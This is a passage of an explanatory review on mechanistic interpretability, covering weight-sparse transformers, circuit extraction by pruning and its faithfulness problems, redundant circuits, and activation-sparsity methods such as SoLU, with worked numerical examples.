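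Two studies of language models suggest that dense training doesn't rule out simpler circuits later. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished dense models further to use less attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. They put a gate on every connection between two positions in the text and minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and its error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

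After the retraining, the circuits for specific tasks had up to 4 times fewer attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, and up to 100 times fewer edges. The original training was as dense as in Zhang's networks, but the later training rewarded simplicity directly and let the remaining weights adapt. This suggests that pruning fails more because of the goal of the retraining than because of its timing. The comparison is loose, however, because Draye and colleagues made attention sparse and left the weights dense.

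Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, raise a different possibility, that pruned networks keep the wrong units. They rewrote each weight matrix W of a trained language model as an approximate product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Replacing a single matrix required no further training of the model, and the resulting circuits usually needed fewer edges than circuits from other methods of finding new units. A densely trained network's computation may therefore have a compact description that pruning could not reveal, because pruning keeps the original neurons.

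Zhang's results don't rule out that other kinds of pruning could do better. Both networks are vision transformers trained with labels on the same images, and Colin and colleagues found that the type of training can affect how readable a network's features are. All the pruning was unstructured, meaning it deleted connections but left every node available for a circuit to use. Structured pruning, which also removes nodes, might give different results. The confidence intervals reflect variation between classes, not between training runs, and no people tried to use the circuits. Zhang suggests testing the hypothesis by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch, which would separate the effect of sparse training from the differences between image and language models.

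## Training language models with most weights at zero

If pruning fails because dense training has already organised the computation, an alternative is to limit the number of nonzero weights during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all the weights to zero while training small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, to write Python code.

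### A fixed budget of weights

Each training step first adjusts the weights as usual to reduce the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a short piece of text). It then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix.

Suppose a matrix has four entries, only two of which may be nonzero, and an update leaves them at 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The procedure keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.8 and −0.5, and sets the others to zero. If the next update changes only the third entry, adding 0.6, the procedure keeps that entry and sets −0.5 to zero. The choice of connections can therefore change until training ends, whereas retraining a pruned network usually holds the removed weights at zero.

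The budget of nonzero weights starts at the full matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that shrinking it gradually helps the models learn. Training continues after the budget reaches its final size. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the idea was to give each neuron a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

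The limit also covers token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. The main exception is a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages the model from spreading a concept across many channels of the residual stream, where a channel is one position in the stream's list of numbers. If a concept occupies ten channels, a neuron needs ten nonzero weights to read all of it. If the concept occupies one channel, the neuron needs only one, and the other nine can be used for something else.

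The models also have a milder limit on activations. At each place where the researchers define nodes, the network keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. In the ablations, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but the models less capable. A moderate limit on activations improved this tradeoff, while a severe limit worsened it. Weight sparsity also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer channels, although nothing limited the stream directly. These experiments varied one constraint while holding the other fixed, so they don't show how much each contributes to the smaller circuits described below.

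### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model must continue the first line of a loop with "in" if it is a "for" loop or a colon if it is a "while" loop. In another, it must complete a line that swaps two variables. Most of the tasks have a rule that a programmer could state in a sentence.

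For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. Their nodes are very fine: single neurons, single attention channels, and single residual channels at the point where a layer reads or writes them. As in Zhang's search for class circuits, each node has a learned on-off switch and stays at its average activation when off. Training adjusts the switches to minimise

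task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch jumps between off and on, so it has no slope for training to follow, and the researchers substituted the slope of a smooth curve. After training, they searched for the number of nodes that just met a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct completion a probability of about 86%. They ran the whole search 256 times for each model and task, with different settings, because the first attempts usually gave poor results.

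The averages come from the model's general training text, not from the task's own examples, which makes the test stricter. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a string or a set, and both examples in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between the two examples, a common alternative to mean ablation, would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, because that part's activations are the same in both. In early experiments, swapping gave better scores, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

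A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its 20 circuits, so it doesn't depend mainly on the largest circuits. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss, and pruned both the same way. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges at every target loss, though the ratio might differ for nodes. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since ablating only their nodes, a tiny fraction of the total, badly damaged performance. However, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) presents evidence that this kind of pruning can find circuits that the full model doesn't use.

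### Closing a quotation

The clearest of the circuits decides how to end a string in Python. A string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In this task, the mark comes straight after an opening parenthesis, and the parenthesis and mark together form one token. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening token writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double marks.
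2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One is positive for either mark, so it detects quotations. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. At the point where the string should end, an attention head in layer 10 looks back through the text. An attention head compares a "query" at the current token with a "key" at each earlier token, and copies a "value" mostly from the tokens that match best. Here the quotation detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value.
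4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Token t receives a share of attention equal to exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(s), where sₜ is the match between its key and the query. If the opening quotation mark has a match of 6 and ten other tokens each have a match of 0, the opening mark receives about 98% of the attention. If the opening mark's value is +1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98, which is enough to choose the right closing mark.

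The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the task almost perfectly. Its two neurons, its key and its value have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find a circuit like this by following the weights, without first choosing a task. They also looked at what the nodes do in ordinary training text. One channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and some of the circuit's other nodes have additional uses.

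### Counting brackets

A better test of understanding is whether researchers can use a circuit to predict something they didn't already know, as they did with the bracket-counting circuit. This circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and one attention channel adds these together to form a bracket detector. The attention head that contains it pays about equal attention to every token, so its output is the detector's average over the text so far:

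depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A second attention head turns this into a yes-or-no decision. It can attend either to the text or to a "sink", a learned option that copies nothing. If the depth signal is high enough, the head attends to the text and writes "nested list" to the residual stream, which makes the model close two brackets.

This method can fail because an average depends on length. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 20 tokens gives a signal of 0.10, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens without new brackets, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model will probably close only one, which is wrong. A flat list with 1 opening bracket in 20 tokens also gives a signal of 0.05. But if a comment before it contains a stray opening bracket, making 2 brackets in 22 tokens, the signal rises to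 0.09 and the model will probably close two brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error. A misleading comment made the model close two brackets on a flat list, and long nested lists made the full, unpruned model close only one. The second error varied with the strength of the channel that carries the depth signal. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires this kind of prediction. Gao and colleagues worked it out from a few nodes, but it concerned the whole model.

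Dense models of similar ability also made this error on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way. If so, sparse models would be useful for studying ordinary ones. However, the researchers didn't trace the circuit in a dense model, which could make the error for another reason.

The bracket circuit took more work to interpret by hand than the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues removed leftover nodes and merged redundant ones by rescaling two channels, which they warn can hide superposition if done carelessly. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

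The researchers could explain their third circuit only in part. It tracks whether the variable "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it. These three tasks looked to be among the simplest, so the other 17 may well be harder to explain.

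### Capability and circuit size

Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

When Gao and colleagues made the models wider by adding neurons and channels but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and their circuits became smaller. In a wider model, each neuron has fewer connections on average, and the connections can be arranged in more ways during training.

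How to interpret this result depends on what one means by a simpler network. By the formula for description length given earlier, specifying the positions of 10,000 nonzero weights takes about 81,000 bits if there are 1 million possible positions, and about 114,000 bits if there are 10 million. The wider network, whose circuits are easier to read, is therefore as simple as the narrower one by the number of nonzero weights, simpler by the fraction of weights that are nonzero, and more complex by description length.

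Weight sparsity did not improve every measure of interpretability either. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two values, "off" and "on". Such a node can be explained by describing when it is on, whereas a node like the bracket counter also carries information in how strongly it is active. At a fixed total number of weights, models with more nonzero weights usually did better on this test, although the results were noisy and these models had larger circuits.

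Many nodes remain polysemantic, particularly in circuits for harder tasks. A concept may still be spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that the models are still too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of nodes, whereas sparse autoencoders can have dictionaries of millions of features.

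### Describing single weights

A circuit explains what a few nodes do on one task, but the same nodes can behave differently on other tasks. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore asked whether a single weight has one short description that holds for all kinds of text.

The method sets a weight to zero and finds the places in the text where this changes the model's predictions most. A language model then uses these places to propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit". Each rule is a small piece of code, so a computer can check it on new text without further judgment from a language model.

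To score a rule, the method removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L is the loss with the weight intact, L₀ is the loss without it, and L₁ is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L) / (L₀ − L)

The method repeats the calculation with the weight present only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 in the first calculation and near 0 in the second. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. A rule that picked half of all positions at random would fail because its recovery would be about 0.5 in both calculations.

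The researchers compared four models. Two were the OpenAI code model and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The other two, one sparse and one dense, are the fairer comparison because they had the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. In the full study, 12 to 31% of the sparse models' nonzero weights had a description that held on new text. The conference abstract reports 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense models.

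The gap widened when they checked how much the scores depended on the choice of text. They scored each weight on ten separate text samples. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores came from differences between weights that held across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia. Almost none of the weights in the dense models had reliably high scores.

Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always did better, so the order of the models matters more than the exact percentages. The rules also cannot express every pattern. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when a rule could use only the current token, because that token doesn't show whether a string is already open. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could also use the eight previous tokens.

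Looking at a neuron's individual weights can reveal more than looking at its overall activity. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. Describing the neuron as one that "detects numbers" is correct but omits these differences between its weights.

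Even in the best model, most nonzero weights had no short description that passed. The descriptions that did pass show when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation, so a person would still have to work out how the weights combine.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply large, full blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, compared with about 60 trillion for other calculations. If the zeros are scattered, the chip must either multiply them anyway or use the slower method. Gao and colleagues do not expect these sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

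They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

Training rewards the bridges for accurate translation. It also runs mixed models, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. It penalises any difference between their predictions and those of the original dense model. This penalty matters because two models could have activations that are easy to translate but use them differently in later layers. There are too many mixtures to train on all of them, so the researchers used only those that cross once.

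They then tested whether a change to one node in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense model. The calculation is

change in dense activations = s × (a′ − a) × d

where a is the node's activation on the current text, a′ is its activation on a contrasting text, d is the part of the decoder that belongs to this node, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

In the first test, the node encoded whether a quotation mark was single or double. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, then changed its activations as though the mark had been single. The model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the node was active on lines that should end in a colon. Changing it in a dense model that had just been given "return True" made the model more likely to write a colon, as it would after "while True". This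 effect was weaker than the one in the first test.

These results show that the sparse model's nodes correspond to directions the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model's circuit has the same steps, since many different circuits could respond to the same change. The researchers also tested only two nodes, which they chose by hand, and used a dense model with four layers.

### Larger models

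Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At the sparsest setting, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has about 10 billion entries in its matrices. Gao's summary of the work says the long-term goal is to interpret every part of a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Barez and colleagues list the size limit and the cost of training as unsolved problems.

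In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used the same method to train a transformer with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They trained versions with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of the weights at zero. The sparsest version had roughly 42 million nonzero weights.

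Some of the proofs needed a single rule of logic and others combined several. Sheng and Fu ablated the components of a sparse model that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy on those proofs fell, while accuracy on the corresponding single-rule proofs stayed mostly the same. This suggests that the method can separate parts of a computation in a model with this many nonzero weights. But the proofs used a small set of fixed rules, so the model had much less to learn than one trained on ordinary code or text.

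Other researchers have avoided the extra computation that sparse training requires by starting from a finished dense model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied their attention gates to GPT-2 and to OLMo, a language model with 7 billion weights. OLMo then used 0.44% of its attention connections, while its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29 and its results on standard tests stayed about the same. OLMo is much larger than any model Gao and colleagues trained, but its weights are still dense, so a person cannot trace its computation neuron by neuron.

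Yan and colleagues compared their sparse factors with weight-sparse training. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 with these factors, then adjusted the 26.8 million nonzero values to recover accuracy. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained with the same number of nonzero weights from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting OpenAI's original training of GPT-2, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion.

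The two models' circuits were about the same size on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit in the sparse-trained model had almost no effect or even improved performance, so the search had not found nodes necessary for the tasks. These poor results may not apply to the models Gao and colleagues studied, which were much sparser. About 68% of this model's weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9% in theirs, and it had no limit on activations.

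## Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can perform a task differently from the full model. Drori examined this in 2026 by repeating the experiments in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* with transformers trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked interpretable, but some of the circuits described computations that the full model doesn't carry out.

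### Circuit size in nodes and in edges

Drori used three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home" and must continue with "she" instead of "he". In the two-person task, it reads a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must choose "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person named. In the question task, it must end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

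Drori measured circuit size by the number of nodes. At the same task loss, the sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the question task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Gao and colleagues measured their 16-fold advantage in edges. Their search removes nodes, and they then count every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge. In a dense model, almost every weight is nonzero, so the count is high even if most of those weights contribute nothing to the task.

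Suppose a circuit has 16 nodes in one layer and 16 in the next. In a dense model, 16 × 16 = 256 edges connect them. In a sparse model where each node in the second layer connects to one node in the first, there are 16 edges. The sparse circuit has one-sixteenth as many edges but the same number of nodes.

Sparse weights alone don't guarantee a result like this. If 1 weight in 1,000 were nonzero and the positions were random, the 256 possible edges would contain about 0.26 nonzero weights on average, too few for the circuit to work. Training must have put connections where the tasks need them. But an unknown part of the 16-fold advantage comes from the sparse model having fewer edges everywhere. Removing the dense model's negligible edges before counting would make the comparison fairer, and Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Fewer edges save a reader work,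 but fewer nodes are stronger evidence that the computation itself has fewer parts.

### Circuits that differ from the full model

Drori tested whether the search could produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do by changing the pronoun task into nonsense. The correct continuation was now "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose correctly more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task took a larger circuit, but still a small one. The nonsense circuit could be using the model's ability to distinguish male from female names, but the model had no reason to have learned to follow those names with "is" and "when" according to gender.

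One circuit for the real pronoun task omits an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the end of the phrase back to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging over the whole phrase passes on little except the name. A person reading this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't search for the name.

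Other nodes changed their meaning when the search removed the nodes around them. One node in a circuit for the question task separates questions from other sentences. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question, so the node can't be helping the model choose the right mark. Similarly, a node in the two-person task tracks the first person's gender in the circuit but not in the full model.

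The two-person task also shows how a circuit can fail on new inputs. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. Drori's largest model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied on the second rule.

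Drori ran the search 100 times on this model from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. Including such prompts in the search would have exposed this mistake, but researchers often won't know in advance which prompts distinguish two possible rules.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

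One cause of these errors is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers in the residual stream so that later parts of the network receive inputs of a consistent size. It divides them by a measure of their overall size, here the root mean square. (LayerNorm also subtracts their average, which the example below leaves out.)

Suppose the stream has four channels and the first one favours "she". Eight nodes each add 1 to this channel, and other nodes fill the remaining channels with unrelated information. The stream is then (8, 16, 8, 4), and its root mean square is √(400/4) = 10. The normalised first channel is 8/10 = 0.8.

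The search then keeps two of the eight nodes and sets the rest to zero. The stream becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), with a root mean square of √(4/4) = 1, so the normalised first channel is 2. The circuit has a quarter of the original signal, but after normalisation the signal is 2.5 times as strong as in the full model. If the score of "she" exceeds that of "he" by twice the normalised value, the probabilities are as follows.

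| | Stream | Divided by | First channel afterwards | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (8, 16, 8, 4) | 10 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Circuit | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Circuit, normalisation frozen | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 0.2 | 60% |

One remedy, shown in the last row, is to freeze the normalisation by running the full model on the same text, saving the numbers it divides by, and using them in the circuit. When Drori did this, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Zhang took a similar precaution with pruned image classifiers.

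Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved results on same-gender prompts in the largest model but made them worse in a smaller one. Drori chose the search settings only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice could explain the difference.

The original experiments have a second source of amplification. After each search, Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, because its confidence was often poorly calibrated. They write that they are unsure whether this step is justified. Like LayerNorm, it can turn a weak signal into a confident answer, and freezing the normalisation would not prevent that.

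### Removing nodes whose effects cancel

A search can also mislead by removing important nodes together when their joint removal doesn't change the answer. Suppose four nodes change the score of "her" relative to "his" by +4, −4, +3 and −1. The total is +2, so the model answers "her". Removing the first two nodes leaves the total at +2, so they seem irrelevant. But removing only the first changes the total to −2, and the model answers "his".

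The search can also remove the −1, leaving a one-node circuit with a score of +3, which is more confident than the full model. Ablating that node in the full model changes the total to −1, so the circuit passes the usual test of necessity even though it omits the two nodes with the largest effects.

Real networks offer far more combinations. There are over 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and some of them could plausibly solve a nonsense task. Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, since unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That may be true of a typical set of ablations, but the search is designed to find the unusual sets that help.

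*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed a stricter definition of an inactive part, partly to exclude cases in which two important parts cancel. The output must stay the same while the part is gradually removed, not only once it is gone. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turned this idea into a search for the most damaging ablation:

1. Choose the parts that supposedly matter and keep them fully on.
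2. Let every other part take any strength from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact).
3. Adjust these strengths to make the model's answer as wrong as possible.
4. If the answer changes, some of the other parts mattered after all.

In the four-node example, this procedure would remove the +4 and leave the −4, which would show that the one-node circuit is incomplete.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a language model with 67 million weights. Their circuits consist of small pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A conventional search found a six-part circuit that raised the probability to 0.895 and had a plausible interpretation. Four parts carry the information that "princess" is female, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also worked when the researchers replaced "princess" with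 "lady". But under adversarial ablation, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

A search that included adversarial ablation kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The researchers did not try to explain all 150. A search that used only random ablation strengths kept 14 parts, and its circuit collapsed in the same way as the six-part one. The six parts include the main routes by which the model produces "her", but they leave out whatever stops it from producing something else.

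Another of their examples shows how ordinary ablation can hide an important part of the model. The task was to close an angle bracket. Removing certain attention parts from the full model cut the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015, but when everything outside the circuit was already switched off, removing the same parts left the probability at about 1.

But adversarial ablation can be too strict. With enough freedom, it can combine tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one and reject a circuit that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues' own division of the model into parts holds up reasonably well under about 20 steps of attack but fails completely by 160. They have no firm answer on how robust a circuit needs to be, and suggest testing the ablations that someone would realistically want to perform.

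### Is sparse training at fault?

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training fails. Drori replaced ablated activations with zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The criticism is weaker for the original bracket-counting circuit, because errors predicted from it also occurred in the full, unpruned model.

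Results for single weights further support sparse training because they don't depend on the search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from Drori's sparse and dense models, so they had no set of removals to choose and LayerNorm had little to amplify. Descriptions held reliably for 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights and 1.5% of the dense model's. However, these percentages don't measure the size of a faithful circuit.

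To settle that question, someone would have to choose a good measure of faithfulness, change the search so that it finds circuits that satisfy the measure, and compare sparse and dense models again. Choosing the measure is difficult. Drori tried checking whether circuits contained the 20 nodes whose individual removal did the most damage, and every circuit examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only keep activations in their normal range, and if so, it would be reasonable to leave them out of an explanation.

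### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers knew of a similar problem before anyone built weight-sparse circuits. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the keys and queries, which determine which tokens an attention head attends to, by keeping only the directions in which these vary most.

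With as few as four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. It agreed considerably less often on new arrangements, though the original handled those almost perfectly. The simplified model seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the original needed on new arrangements.

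Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the best-matching token, which it nearly did already. This version was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested deeper than any in training, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original model's accuracy on them.

The researchers also tested models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but no less well on Java code with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest on tasks that require precise attention, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in a language outside the training data.

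*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) helps explain why. It describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two directions along which its activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better. The amount of variation along a direction therefore doesn't show how much the network depends on it, so an explanation with few dimensions can omit what matters on difficult inputs.

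### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that reproduces the model's answers perfectly may be one of many that do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a network small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the researchers wanted to know whether they could tell from the network's structure which method it used.

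One study found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because each function had less spare capacity to use.

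Méloux and colleagues point out that this matters only for some purposes. If two explanations make the same predictions and allow the same control over the network, an engineer can use either. Both would count as understanding under the definition Sharkey and colleagues proposed, as long as they also agreed on new inputs. In Drori's two-person task, the explanations disagree on new inputs.

Language models much larger than the XOR network have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must work out which of two people receives something. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Both circuits were 100% accurate. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

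Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many distinct mechanisms for the task, with little overlap. Their results could also mean that the search assembles some of these circuits by switching off everything that would interfere with them. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges remained. Either those 96 edges are vital to the second circuit or the rest of the network interferes with it, and in both cases it is not an independent backup.

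*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides clearer evidence of redundancy. It looked for small groups of neurons behind 16 predictions. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the predicted word, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, most of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons could produce the same prediction.

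The search criterion also affects how many different circuits the search finds. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to give the right answer with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges under the first criterion and 34% under the second. The stricter criterion also produced larger circuits, averaging 499 edges instead of 320.

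## Making few neurons active at a time

Researchers can limit how many of a network's neurons are active on any one input, rather than limiting its weights. They hope this will give each neuron a clearer meaning. Most attempts concern the MLP layers of transformers. These layers process each token separately, and their neurons are often polysemantic.

### How to limit activations

One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

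λ × Σ|hᵢ|

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and λ sets the strength. This is known as an L1 penalty. Suppose a feature needs a list of activations with length 1. Spreading it equally over four neurons gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and costs 2λ, while putting it on one neuron gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and costs λ. The penalty therefore favours single neurons, but it doesn't fix how many are active.

Another method changes the activation function so that neurons in a layer compete. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each activation by its share of the layer's total after exponentiation:

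SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(x)

The SoLU activation function turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the large values suppress the small ones. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. The small values rarely become exactly zero.

The strictest method, TopK, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, much as Gao and colleagues did with weights. The limit is exact, but it is the same for simple and complicated inputs.

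### SoLU and hidden features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the second method in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They trained transformers of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, with and without SoLU. Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 pieces of text in which it was strongly active and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

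In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion weights, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues don't know why. Neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise.

SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after it removed this cost, but also gave features that SoLU had suppressed a way through. In the simplified version of LayerNorm used earlier, the shrunken activations (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) become (1, 1, 1, 1) again. More generally, LayerNorm cancels the bottom half of the SoLU formula:

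LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

SoLU still makes large activations larger relative to small ones in the same layer. But when it shrinks all of a layer's activations, the change shows up in the activations people inspect without affecting the rest of the model.

To check whether this happened, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The researcher knew which examples were which, so this evidence is informal. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole improvement.

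Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their test. A neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, and a design that favours large activations may make neurons easier to interpret only when they are strongly active.

### Why one active neuron can have several meanings

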